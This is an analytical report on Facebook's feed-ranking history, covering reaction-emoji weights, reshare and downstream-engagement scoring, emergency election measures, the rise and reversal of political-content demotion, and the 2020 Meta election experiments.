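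A bigger problem affected demotions of every kind. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. Halving an ordinary post's score, from 400 to 200 for example, moves it below many of its competitors, but a post with a billion points still has 500 million after halving and stays at the top of the feed. It would take 21 halvings to reduce its score to about 477, roughly that of an average post.

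Merrill and Oremus don't explain how a score could get so high. A simple weighted sum of probabilities couldn't produce it, because no probability exceeds 1, so the sum can't exceed the total of the weights. The real formula must have contained something else, such as boosts that multiplied one another or predicted numbers of comments instead of probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

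Cutting the score of such posts by a fixed proportion isn't enough unless the platform also limits the score or the weights used to calculate it. Facebook eventually limited the weight for live video. According to an internal document, the high weight had helped cause "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook capped the weight at 60, a tenth of its former maximum.

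### The proposals that Facebook turned down

By July 2019, employees were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several emojis to that of a like, or to zero. A version from late 2019 kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes each because they seemed safer. Its supporters pointed out that changing a few numbers would be easy and raise "fewer policy concerns" than building software to recognise toxic comments. The change required only that senior staff be "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types".

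At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply the change worldwide. A colleague later explained that "the voice of caution won out" and that the company had chosen not to distinguish between emotions. In a later debate about posts that might subvert democratic norms, another employee suggested removing the angry button altogether, but Facebook kept the button and its weight.

Facebook was already judging emotions when it made an angry click worth more than a like. It could have avoided this by giving every button one point. Its caution is still understandable, because a company that decides which emotions deserve to be seen can expect accusations of bias.

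Further research then found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This weakened the original case for giving points for emojis, since Facebook had adopted MSI partly to encourage people to post more. In early 2020, Facebook cut all the emojis to 1.5 points.

This cut didn't visibly improve the news that people engaged with. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* found that engagement with news links fell after the changes of early 2020, as one would expect, but that low-quality sources became more prevalent and the ideological gap widened. The paper describes this as hard to reconcile with lower weights. Comments, whose weight stayed high, may have partly replaced the emojis in raising posts' ranking. The pandemic and the American election campaign also changed the news that year, and the data cover what people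 responded to, which can differ from what they saw.

### September 2020

In the summer, employees again considered treating anger differently. By then they were choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5, and they asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable", according to a document of 31 July that Metz quotes. The difference was small, since the angry post in the table would have had 130 points at 0.5 and 100 at zero, but zero allowed Facebook to say that it gave no credit for anger.

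An internal post of 15 September announced that the new weights would take effect around 1 October. Anger went to zero, while "love" and "sad" rose to 2. "Haha" and "wow" kept a weight between 1 and 1.5, depending on the account, although researchers had linked them to harmful posts too. An internal report from July had found that the more "haha" reactions a civic post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy or important.

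At the same time, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed. The new rule was easy to get around. Employees replying to the announcement were already complaining about spam that promised a discount code to anyone who commented "OK" or "Yes", both of which still counted.

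### What happened at zero

Facebook had kept anger as a ranking signal for three years out of concern for engagement and for appearing neutral. When it set the weight of anger to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one of the documents, people were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that "there wasn't a trade-off after all".

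This is the most direct evidence on the angry reaction, because it concerns what people saw after the weight changed. But the published account omits how much less misinformation users got, how many users the data scientists studied and for how long, and whether they ran an A/B test of the angry weight alone. If they compared the feed before and after the whole package of September changes, the higher weight for "love" and the removal of empty comments could explain some of the improvement. So could outside events, since a presidential election was a month away.

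The length of the test matters most for the claim about activity, because a short test can miss slow effects. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Facebook switched off some of its quality adjustments, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Activity that is unchanged after a few weeks could therefore still rise or fall later, and this precedent makes a rise somewhat more likely.

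A post could still gain some reach by making people angry after the angry reaction's weight fell to zero. People who are angry enough to click an emoji may also comment or share, and Facebook still gave points for reshares. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of front-page news articles in Mexico by De León and Trilling, who compared four emojis and found that angry reactions had the strongest link with resharing. A large increase in angry reactions (two standard deviations) went with 21 per cent more reshares.

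Lever, the Facebook spokeswoman, told the *Washington Post* in October 2021 that the angry reaction's weight was still zero. She said Facebook was also working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

### Did anger count for much in the first place?

Some readers of the *Washington Post* article took it to mean that Facebook had singled out anger. Fortune (2021) wrote that the angry emoji "is five times more potent" than a like, without mentioning that "love" had been given the same weight. It also used the present tense, a year after Facebook had set the angry reaction's weight to zero.

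Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article had encouraged this mistake. The headline and main graphic set anger against the like button, so a reader could easily miss that all five emojis had the same weight. Techdirt's writer had missed it himself on first reading, and he proposed a headline about new emojis and "unintended consequences". This criticism of the presentation is fair, but Techdirt also mistakenly praised Facebook for reducing anger to four points within a year while leaving the other emojis at five. The 2018 cut applied to all the emojis, and anger did not get its own weight until September 2020, so Facebook corrected the problem more slowly than Techdirt suggested.

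The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argued that "love" must have had far more influence on the feed than "angry", because people used it some 25 to 30 times as often. A Facebook document from 2020 gives weekly clicks for three of the buttons, so this claim can be checked at the original weight of 5.

| Button | Clicks a week | Points at the original weights | Share of these points |
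|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 63 billion | 63 billion | 52.4% |
| Love | 11 billion | 55 billion | 45.8% |
| Angry | 429 million | 2.1 billion | 1.8% |

The calculation combines clicks from 2020 with a weight from 2017, but the result is clear enough. Angry reactions supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three buttons, and a smaller share of all points, because the table omits comments, shares and the other emojis. The Cato Institute is right that the weight of 5 did much more for posts that people loved than for posts that angered them. These figures count against the claim that Facebook's feed ran mainly on angry reactions.

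But a feed ranks individual posts, and a signal that hardly matters on average can matter a great deal for some of them. At the rates in the table, a post with 1,000 likes would have about 175 loves and 7 angry reactions. If angry reactions were spread evenly, they would add 34 points to a total of nearly 1,900, and removing them would barely change the order of the feed. If they all fell on one post in fifty, each of those posts would have about 340 of them, worth 1,700 points. That would nearly double the post's score, even though angry reactions would still make up only 1.8 per cent of points across the platform.

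One in fifty is an invented figure, and real angry reactions won't be as concentrated. But they were not spread evenly either, since Facebook itself found that they were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. This largely answers the critics on the question of harm, though they remain right about how the formula treated the other emojis. It would also explain the result at zero, because removing less than 2 per cent of the points should have little effect on how much people use Facebook, while the posts that relied on anger would lose a large part of their score.

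The Cato Institute also defended the higher weight, arguing that a button people choose less often is a stronger sign of interest than the default like. This is plausible for "love", but by the same reasoning anger, the least used emoji, would get the highest weight. Choosing a rarely used reaction may well show that someone felt strongly about a post without showing that they want to see another like it.

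### Anger and protest

Some Facebook employees defended anger. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. A report of police violence may get thousands of angry reactions because it is true and important.

The 2019 finding doesn't refute this, because harmful posts can attract more angry reactions each while legitimate posts still receive most of the total. Suppose that 2 per cent of civic posts are misinformation and that each attracts three times as many angry reactions as other civic posts. Misinformation would then receive only about 6 per cent of the angry reactions, and the rest would go to posts with nothing false in them, some of which people need to see.

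That is a serious objection to demoting posts for the anger they cause, as Facebook began to do in 2019, because a rule based on the proportion of angry reactions could push the report of police violence down the feed along with the hoax. The objection is weaker against giving angry reactions a weight of zero. The report then loses the points it got for angry reactions but keeps those for likes, comments and shares, so in 2020 it could still gain points when outraged people shared it.

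## Reshares and political posts on Facebook, 2019 to 2026

After 2018, Facebook's ranking rewarded shares in two ways. A post earned points directly for a predicted share, as it did for a predicted comment. It also earned points through downstream MSI, for the interactions other people were expected to have with the post after the user shared it. From 2019, employees proposed several ways to stop reshares from spreading false and violent posts, and Facebook adopted some of them, mostly for politics and health or for countries in crisis. In 2021 it began to give less weight to comments and shares on political posts, and in January 2025 it ended its policy of showing people less politics.

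### How downstream MSI worked

According to Hagey and Horwitz, a post was more likely to appear in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose Saanvi's holiday photo and a rumour about a local election are both candidates for the top of Juan's feed. The system first estimates what Juan will do with each post, then how many comments and shares each would get from his friends, and from their friends, if he shared it.

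Facebook doesn't publish its formula, but a simple version would multiply the chance that Juan shares a post by the points his share would receive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Points from Juan's own predicted actions | Chance that he shares it | Points his share would collect | Downstream points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
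| Election rumour | 0.6 | 4% | 25 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The photo ranks first if only Juan's own actions count. Downstream MSI also counts what his friends might do with the rumour, so it puts the rumour at the top of his feed, even though there is a 96 per cent chance that he won't share it.

The effect also compounds along the chain, because the feeds of Juan's friends use the same prediction. Suppose each share of a post leads on average to R further shares. One share then produces a total of 1 + R + R² + … shares, or 1 / (1 − R) if R is below 1. If a better place in the feed brings 20 per cent more reshares at every step, an R of 0.2 becomes 0.24, and the total rises from 1.25 shares to 1.32, a gain of 5 per cent. An R of 0.8 becomes 0.96, and the total rises from 5 shares to 25. Even an equal boost for every post would therefore favour the ones that travel far, and downstream MSI gave those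 posts the largest boost. Real chains stop sooner than the formula implies, because friends have friends in common and a post runs out of new people to reach.

Facebook had promoted MSI as a way to get friends talking. Someone at the fifth step of a chain may not know the author or most of the people who passed the post on, but their comments could still help put it in Juan's feed.

### What spread through reshares

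In internal memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

*The Case to Reform the Share Button, According to Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) gives figures from "Deep Reshares and Misinformation", an internal Facebook report from spring 2019. A post that reached someone as a share of a share was four times as likely to be misinformation as a typical photo or link on Facebook. After a few more shares, it was five to ten times as likely. The pattern was stronger in some countries, including India.

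How much these ratios matter depends on how common misinformation was to begin with. If it made up 1 in 1,000 typical posts, it would make up 4 in 1,000 shares of shares and at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent, of posts further down the chain. The ratios may also be somewhat too high. If the researchers relied on fact-checkers' ratings, and fact-checkers mostly examined posts that were already spreading, the researchers would have missed false posts that never spread beyond the author's friends.

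The report also doesn't show that resharing makes posts worse. False stories may just be more surprising, so people reshare them more. But downstream MSI would have favoured them either way, because it gave posts points for spreading far.

Giglietto (2026) summarises an analysis of 130,448 web links in data that Meta released to researchers, covering 2017 to 2021. Across these links, each additional share was associated with about 56 more views, after controlling for clicks. The shares can't have caused all of those extra views, since a link that more people see will also get more shares.

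### Three ways to slow a post down

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the author. He wrote that harmful posts could go viral "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". He also cited complaints from political operatives and publishers about recent ranking changes.

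Later work at Facebook produced two more remedies. One would slow any post spreading quickly through a chain of reshares, and the other would remove downstream MSI from the ranking score.

A demotion of deep reshares depends only on how far a post has travelled, and a speed limit only on how fast. Neither requires software that can identify false claims, so both are useful in languages where Facebook has no such software. But both would also hold back a missing-person appeal that travelled far and fast. Removing downstream MSI is the mildest of the three measures because it penalises nothing. People could still share the election rumour, and Juan could still see it, but its ranking in his feed would depend on his own predicted response. Removal also avoids a problem that employees had found with demotions in 2019, which was that halving a post's score did little if the score was already very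 high.

### Spring 2020 and Zuckerberg's condition

Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false ones in early tests, and that Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. They don't give the size of the reduction.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then took a set of proposals to Zuckerberg. One was to extend the change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote in an April 2020 memo to colleagues about the meeting. She said he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

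Zuckerberg was asking whether Facebook could fix a side effect of pursuing MSI without lowering MSI, which was hard to do. MSI counted comments and shares, and downstream MSI predicted which posts would produce more of them. If the prediction worked at all, removing it would almost certainly lower MSI. But the word "material" allowed a small drop, and a change limited to politics and health could stay within that limit because such posts are a small part of most people's feeds.

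There is a case for his caution, because the evidence concerned false posts on certain subjects, whereas the change would have affected everything people pass on, including fundraisers and family news. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the *Journal* that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how its 2018 change might backfire. The same complexity could have made the next change backfire. But that risk is a reason to test a change thoroughly, then weigh the harm it prevents against the engagement lost. Under the condition as Stepanov recorded it, a material loss of engagement would rule out the change, however much harm it prevented.

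### The "Big Levers" plan

Because the change applied only to civic and health posts, it relied on a software classifier to identify them. Employees working on societal violence wrote that the classifier had poor coverage in many of the countries they considered most at risk. In those countries, the change would miss many of the posts it was meant to cover.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, sets out how they hoped to deal with this. Gizmodo lists it in its directory of the Haugen documents. It is a plan for an experiment, and contains no results. The authors wanted to compare three measures for use in a crisis:

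- a limit on the speed of reshares
- a demotion of posts at a "reshare depth" of two or more
- the removal of downstream MSI for posts of every kind

The depth rule was narrower than the data scientist's 2019 idea. If Saanvi posts something and Juan shares it, Juan's cousin, who doesn't know Saanvi, sees a deep reshare in the 2019 sense. But a depth of two requires two sharers in a chain, so the rule would apply only once the cousin had shared the post too.

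The experiment was to run for one month in most of the top-tier at-risk countries, excluding the United States. It would cover 4 per cent of users, with 3 per cent split among three test conditions and 1 per cent in a control group. The team would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and the number of sessions. Essential content was presumably included to check that the changes being tested didn't also hide posts that people need in an emergency.

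The authors gave two reasons for measures that ignore what a post is about. Such measures could fill the gaps left by fact-checkers and classifiers, and they would be "more defensible" because Facebook would be changing how posts spread without judging individual ones. A colleague asked in the comments whether there was evidence from at-risk countries, since the linked data on reshare depth came only from the United States. Another employee answered that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, which had reduced inflammatory content. The employee added that the experiment would provide "more robust data".

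Even a well-run version of this experiment would probably have understated what the measures could do. If each condition had 1 per cent of users, nearly every post that reached someone in a test group would have come through people outside it, whose feeds still favoured reshares. The test could show what happens when one person in a hundred sees fewer deep reshares, but not what happens when a post's spread slows at every step, which is the reason for having such a measure. It could also have understated the loss of engagement for the same reason. And if each condition tested a single measure, as the design suggests, the team would not have learned how well the measures worked together, although the authors said they wanted to know this.

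### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Facebook briefly went further in the United States. It had prepared 63 temporary changes for the November 2020 election. Employees called them "break glass" measures, after the instruction on a fire alarm. Most of the details remain secret, but a leaked memo by investigators for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack describes twelve of the measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, summarises the memo, which he helped to write.

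Some of the twelve used "proportional demotion". If Facebook's software was 30 per cent confident that a post was hate speech or incited violence, it cut the post's distribution by 30 per cent, and if it was 90 per cent confident, by 90 per cent. According to Jackson, internal messages suggest that this worked very well, but only if Facebook was willing to act when the software's confidence was low. The software was not accurate enough to identify most of the harmful posts with high confidence. Executives hesitated at first but gradually agreed. If the percentages were accurate, seven in ten of the posts with a 30 per cent rating would have broken no rule but still lost 30 per cent of their distribution.

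Facebook also demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, news publishers with low quality scores, and users who repeatedly posted things fact-checkers had rated false. It withdrew most of this within weeks. It ended the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and proportional demotion in early December, while supporters of Donald Trump were organising the "Stop the Steal" movement in Facebook groups. After the Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, the company brought these measures back and also cut the maximum weight for live video to 60. It ended the voter-fraud measure again at the end of January.

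A few changes lasted. Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old because it had trouble telling whether a new group was political, and as far as is publicly known, it has kept this rule. It withdrew other restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced harm but also greatly reduced the growth of groups.

The memo, as Jackson describes it, shows that Facebook had the tools and thought them worth using in an emergency. It doesn't fully support his conclusion that Meta could solve the problem of untrustworthy information if it optimised for news quality, because he gives no measurements of how much false content each tool removed. The dates also don't show that keeping the measures through December would have prevented the riot.

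### Less weight for comments and shares on political posts

In February 2021, Facebook began testing a broader change, which it presented as a response to users who were tired of politics. Stepanov and Gupta announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that the company would temporarily show fewer political posts to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States, and would survey them about the result. It exempted official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities. Stepanov had put the earlier proposals to Zuckerberg ten months before.

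On 31 August, Facebook reported that some tests now put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. Backstrom, the vice president for ranking, told the *Journal* that the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Facebook had thus accepted for political posts much of what its employees had argued since 2018.

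By May 2022, people in the tests were reporting that they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Facebook applied the changes worldwide in July because, it said, the new weights were an effective way to "reduce the amount of political content people experience in their Feed". Reducing political content is a different aim from reducing false or spiteful political content, but one change of weight can serve both, as an example with invented scores shows.

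| Post | Points from likes and other signals | Points from predicted comments and shares | Score before | Score if those points fall by 80% for politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an opponent | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Explanation of a tax plan | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| Photo of a cake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The explanatory post moves above the attack post, as the European parties might have wished in 2019. But both drop below the cake post, whose comments and shares still count in full. Lowering the weight only for politics improves the choice among political posts, but it also demotes politics as a whole.

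Facebook's Stepanov and Gupta had warned in August 2021 that the tests would affect "public affairs content more broadly" and that publishers might lose traffic. In April 2023 they announced that the ranking would rely more on surveys in which users said which posts were informative or worth their time, and would avoid showing several political posts in a row. By then, less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their feeds was political.

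### News posts from 2021 to 2024

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, tried to measure how this affected news. The team includes Dominik Batorski, who had analysed the Polish parties' posts. They collected 5.24 million posts that 40 national news organisations in the United States published on Facebook between January 2016 and February 2025, which drew 7.9 billion reactions. Only Meta knows how many people saw each post, so the researchers used reactions as a stand-in for views. They compared these posts with about 396,000 from 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

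The researchers used a statistical procedure to identify eleven dates at which the level or trend of reactions changed. They then estimated the average number of reactions to a typical outlet's post in the periods between those dates.

| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 to April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
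| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| From December 2024 | 1,193 |

Reactions to news fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, although the outlets were posting as much as before. Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78 per cent. To estimate the effect of the ranking, the researchers divided the proportional change for news by that for the other pages, a ratio form of difference-in-differences. On the overall figures, 0.22 divided by 1.78 is about 0.12, so news received roughly an eighth of the reactions it would have had if it had followed the same trend as the other pages.

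That estimate is probably too large. The fall of 78 per cent is measured from a peak that included the first year of the pandemic and a presidential election, when people reacted to news far more than usual. Measured from the period before that peak, the fall is about 66 per cent. The method also assumes that reactions to news and to the comparison pages would have moved in parallel without Facebook's changes, but the end of an election reduces interest in news without reducing interest in Netflix, one of the comparison pages.

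The dates fit the announcements only loosely. The researchers place one of the two sharpest drops in April 2022, a month before Facebook announced a wider expansion of its tests and three months before the worldwide launch. They also compiled 399 policy announcements by the company, about one every eight days, so any turning point would probably fall near one.

Still, the best explanation is that the ranking had a large effect. Visits to the outlets' own websites held fairly steady, which counts against a general loss of interest in news. The 2024 presidential election brought nothing close to the 2020 peak. Reactions nearly doubled around the time Meta changed its policy, though Donald Trump's return to office may explain part of that increase.

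Outlets with low reliability ratings lost the most. Over the whole period they averaged 2,924 reactions per post, against 915 for the most reliable outlets, but all groups fell to similarly low levels during the years of reduced visibility. Facebook therefore removed much of the unreliable outlets' advantage, but also took away a large part of the reliable outlets' audience. The study can't separate the effect of the lower weights on comments and shares from that of the other measures of those years, so it doesn't show whether a more selective change could have reduced the advantage of unreliable outlets without costing reliable ones so much of their audience.

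### The return of political posts

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would show people more politics again and end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, which relies on sources and an internal document, reports that Meta also made a less visible change, telling its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation in the United States. Meta's own analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90 per cent. The company declined to comment to Platformer, but its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had written that Meta was demoting too much content that its systems merely predicted might break the rules. Demoting too much is a known weakness of acting on low-confidence predictions, as Facebook had done in the winter of 2020.

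*To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that the press focused on the wrong part of the announcement. Fact-checking had always been very limited, with an estimated 302 checks in the United States in January 2020. The effects would depend much more on whether Meta also went back to ranking political posts higher for comments and shares, and whether it stopped demoting long reshare chains, which it had done to protect people in Ethiopia.

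In *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, Meta writes that it will "begin to treat" political content "more like other types of content" and may recommend political posts from accounts that people don't follow. The policy mentions "direct and indirect signals" but doesn't give their weights. If Facebook again ranks political posts the same way as other posts, predicted comments and shares should count for more than they did in 2022, but that is an inference.

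Users can still choose to see less politics, but the default has changed. When Facebook introduced the setting in September 2024, users could see more political posts by changing the default. By May 2025, according to Stepanov and Gupta, changing the default meant seeing fewer. People who never open the settings menu have therefore gone from seeing less politics to seeing more.

In March 2026, the BBC reported claims by more than a dozen insiders from Meta and TikTok. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal material such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said senior management, citing Meta's fallen share price, told his team to allow more of it because the company was losing ground to TikTok. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who, he believed, reported directly to Zuckerberg.

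Meta denied this, saying "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," and pointed to its strict policies and its investment in safety over the past decade. Tim's claim was slightly different. He described a decision to stop limiting certain posts, which can be enough to make them spread in a feed ranked by predicted engagement, even if nobody decides to promote them. His claim comes from one anonymous former employee, and the BBC article gives no date for the decision and no measurement of its effect.

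The BBC also saw internal documents from Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta. At least one contains the same sentences about fast food and misaligned incentives as the November 2018 memo on outrage, so it is not new evidence. According to another, people engage more with posts that offend their moral beliefs, so "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it".

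Eight days after the BBC's report, Rebecca Stimson, Meta's public policy director for the United Kingdom, told British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that misinformation is "not good for business" because users don't want to see it and advertisers don't want to appear beside it. The transcript, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), also records her saying that Meta still uses fact-checkers in Britain and that about 95 per cent of people don't forward a post labelled false or misleading. Platformer gives the same percentage from a 2020 Facebook announcement, but for people who declined to view a post after seeing the warning. When the committee's chair asked whether Meta's platforms now carried more misinformation than a year earlier, Stimson offered to send the statistics later.

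## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Outsiders have struggled to judge Facebook's internal studies because the leaked accounts often leave out sample sizes and methods. In the autumn of 2020, the company worked with academics on randomised trials in its live feeds, and *Science* published two of them in July 2023. One trial gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The other removed all reshares from some Facebook users' feeds. Both changes substantially altered what people saw, but the researchers detected no change in political polarisation.

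### Who took part

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side, according to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Meta said it had no power to restrict the findings, though it was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies "rigorous" but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

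In August 2020, an invitation to take part appeared at the top of users' feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw it, and 193,880 (1.3 per cent) agreed to share their activity and answer five surveys. About 23,000 of these users took part in the reshare trial, according to Princeton's public affairs school, where Andrew Guess, lead author of both papers, works (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The chronological trial had about as many participants on Facebook, plus a separate group on Instagram. Both trials ran from late September to late December, spanning the presidential election on 3 November.

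People who volunteer for such a study aren't typical users. Even those who kept the usual feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user. The researchers weighted their main results by predicted ideology, number of friends, days active and similar traits to make them more representative. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as willingness to join a study.

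### What changed in the feed

The table compares the two altered feeds with the usual ranked feed. "Like-minded" sources are friends, Pages and Groups that share the user's political leaning.

| Outcome on Facebook | Usual ranked feed | Chronological feed | Ranked feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time, compared with the average US user | 73% more | 37% more | 64% more |
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
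| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | (baseline) | up by more than two-thirds | down |
| News knowledge | (baseline) | no detectable change | lower among participants |
| Polarisation | (baseline) | no detectable change | no detectable change |

People with the chronological feed therefore spent about 21 per cent less time on Facebook than the control group (1.37 divided by 1.73 is 0.79), and they liked, commented and reshared less. Prithvi Iyer gives the fall in time as 73 per cent, apparently mistaking the control group's figure for the effect. He also reports that participants moved some of that time to other platforms, with time on TikTok rising by 36 per cent and on YouTube by 20 per cent.

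The chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Each had made up only about 3 per cent of the control group's feed. On Instagram, neither change was statistically significant. Political content on Facebook increased by 15.2 per cent, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's own press release. If that is a relative increase, politics went from 13.5 to about 15.6 per cent of the feed.

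Removing reshares had a smaller effect on use, with participants spending about 5 per cent less time on Facebook. Posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, and posts from Groups and Pages took their place. Evidently, much of what friends had shared was other people's material. Political news fell by more than half, probably from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent of the feed. Prithvi Iyer gives these two figures for untrustworthy sources, but such sources supplied only about 3 per cent of the feed to begin with.

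The missing reshares also included reliable news. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found clear decreases in news knowledge among participants, although the researchers were less certain that this would hold for all users. A platform that removed every reshare would therefore reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources partly by giving people less news.

### What the null result excludes

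The researchers measured both issue polarisation, which is disagreement about policy, and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Surveys measure affective polarisation by asking people, for example, to rate how warmly they feel towards Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100.

Neither feed detectably changed either measure. Participants whose feeds had no reshares also gave answers similar to the control group's on trust in the media, the legitimacy of the election and support for political violence. A related trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third for a random subset of its 23,377 participants and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

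A trial that finds "no detectable change" may still have missed a small effect. The chronological trial was large enough to detect an average effect on affective polarisation of 0.032 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary; if it were 25 points, this effect would be less than one point. The estimates were uncertain by about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, so an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is very unlikely, but one of two or three hundredths is still possible.

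That is a precise result by the standards of survey research, but it is less reassuring when compared with the national trend. Boxell and colleagues estimated in 2022 that affective polarisation in the United States had grown by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. Participants had used the new feeds for only about six weeks, on average, when they answered, yet the trials could have missed an effect as large as a year of that growth. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a later trial of reranked feeds, found a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, which the 2020 trials could easily have missed.

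We can't tell from these trials whether small effects would build up over years or fade within weeks. But polarisation had been rising long before Facebook, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Both are reasons to doubt that social media explains most of the national trend.

Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023) that surveys of settled attitudes are the wrong place to look for effects. Iyer worked at Facebook for more than four years on the effects of its ranking. They cite an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which even big changes to the algorithm didn't affect what people said about meaningfulness and well-being. The researchers who ran it recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead. This is a good reason not to read too much into the null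 result, although it also means that the trials provide no positive evidence of polarisation. The surveys could detect some effects, since they did pick up the loss of news knowledge.

### The dispute over the control group

The trials compared the altered feeds with Facebook's standard feed, which was unusual that autumn because Facebook was introducing the 63 emergency measures it had prepared for the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these measures. They wrote that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed would.

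Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often users viewed links to news sites. They sorted more than a thousand sources by ratings for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than before. The trial ran until 23 December, so 51 of its 91 days fell within this period.

Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency measures it would have been 22 to 32 per cent lower. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's was about 59. Without the measures, it would have been about 78 if they had reduced it by 24 per cent throughout the trial, or about 68 if they had done so for only 51 days. The two datasets define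 untrustworthy sources differently, so these figures are only indicative, but they support the letter's claim that the measures may explain a considerable part of the difference.

Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the dates don't match exactly and that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate. Bandy and Diakopoulos, who studied traffic to news sites in the same period, had found that an emergency measure meant to promote credible sources had little effect. Bagchi and colleagues consider the results compatible because their own study measured average views per news item, while the earlier one measured total referrals.

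The original paper included a caveat that its results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the control condition changed during the trial. Guess and many of his co-authors discussed the emergency measures at greater length in another paper from the project, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that, as far as they could tell, Facebook's policies on ranking and feed integrity hadn't changed significantly during the election period, and they treated the emergency measures as separate content moderation decisions. The academics had asked Meta for more details about the measures but hadn't received any.

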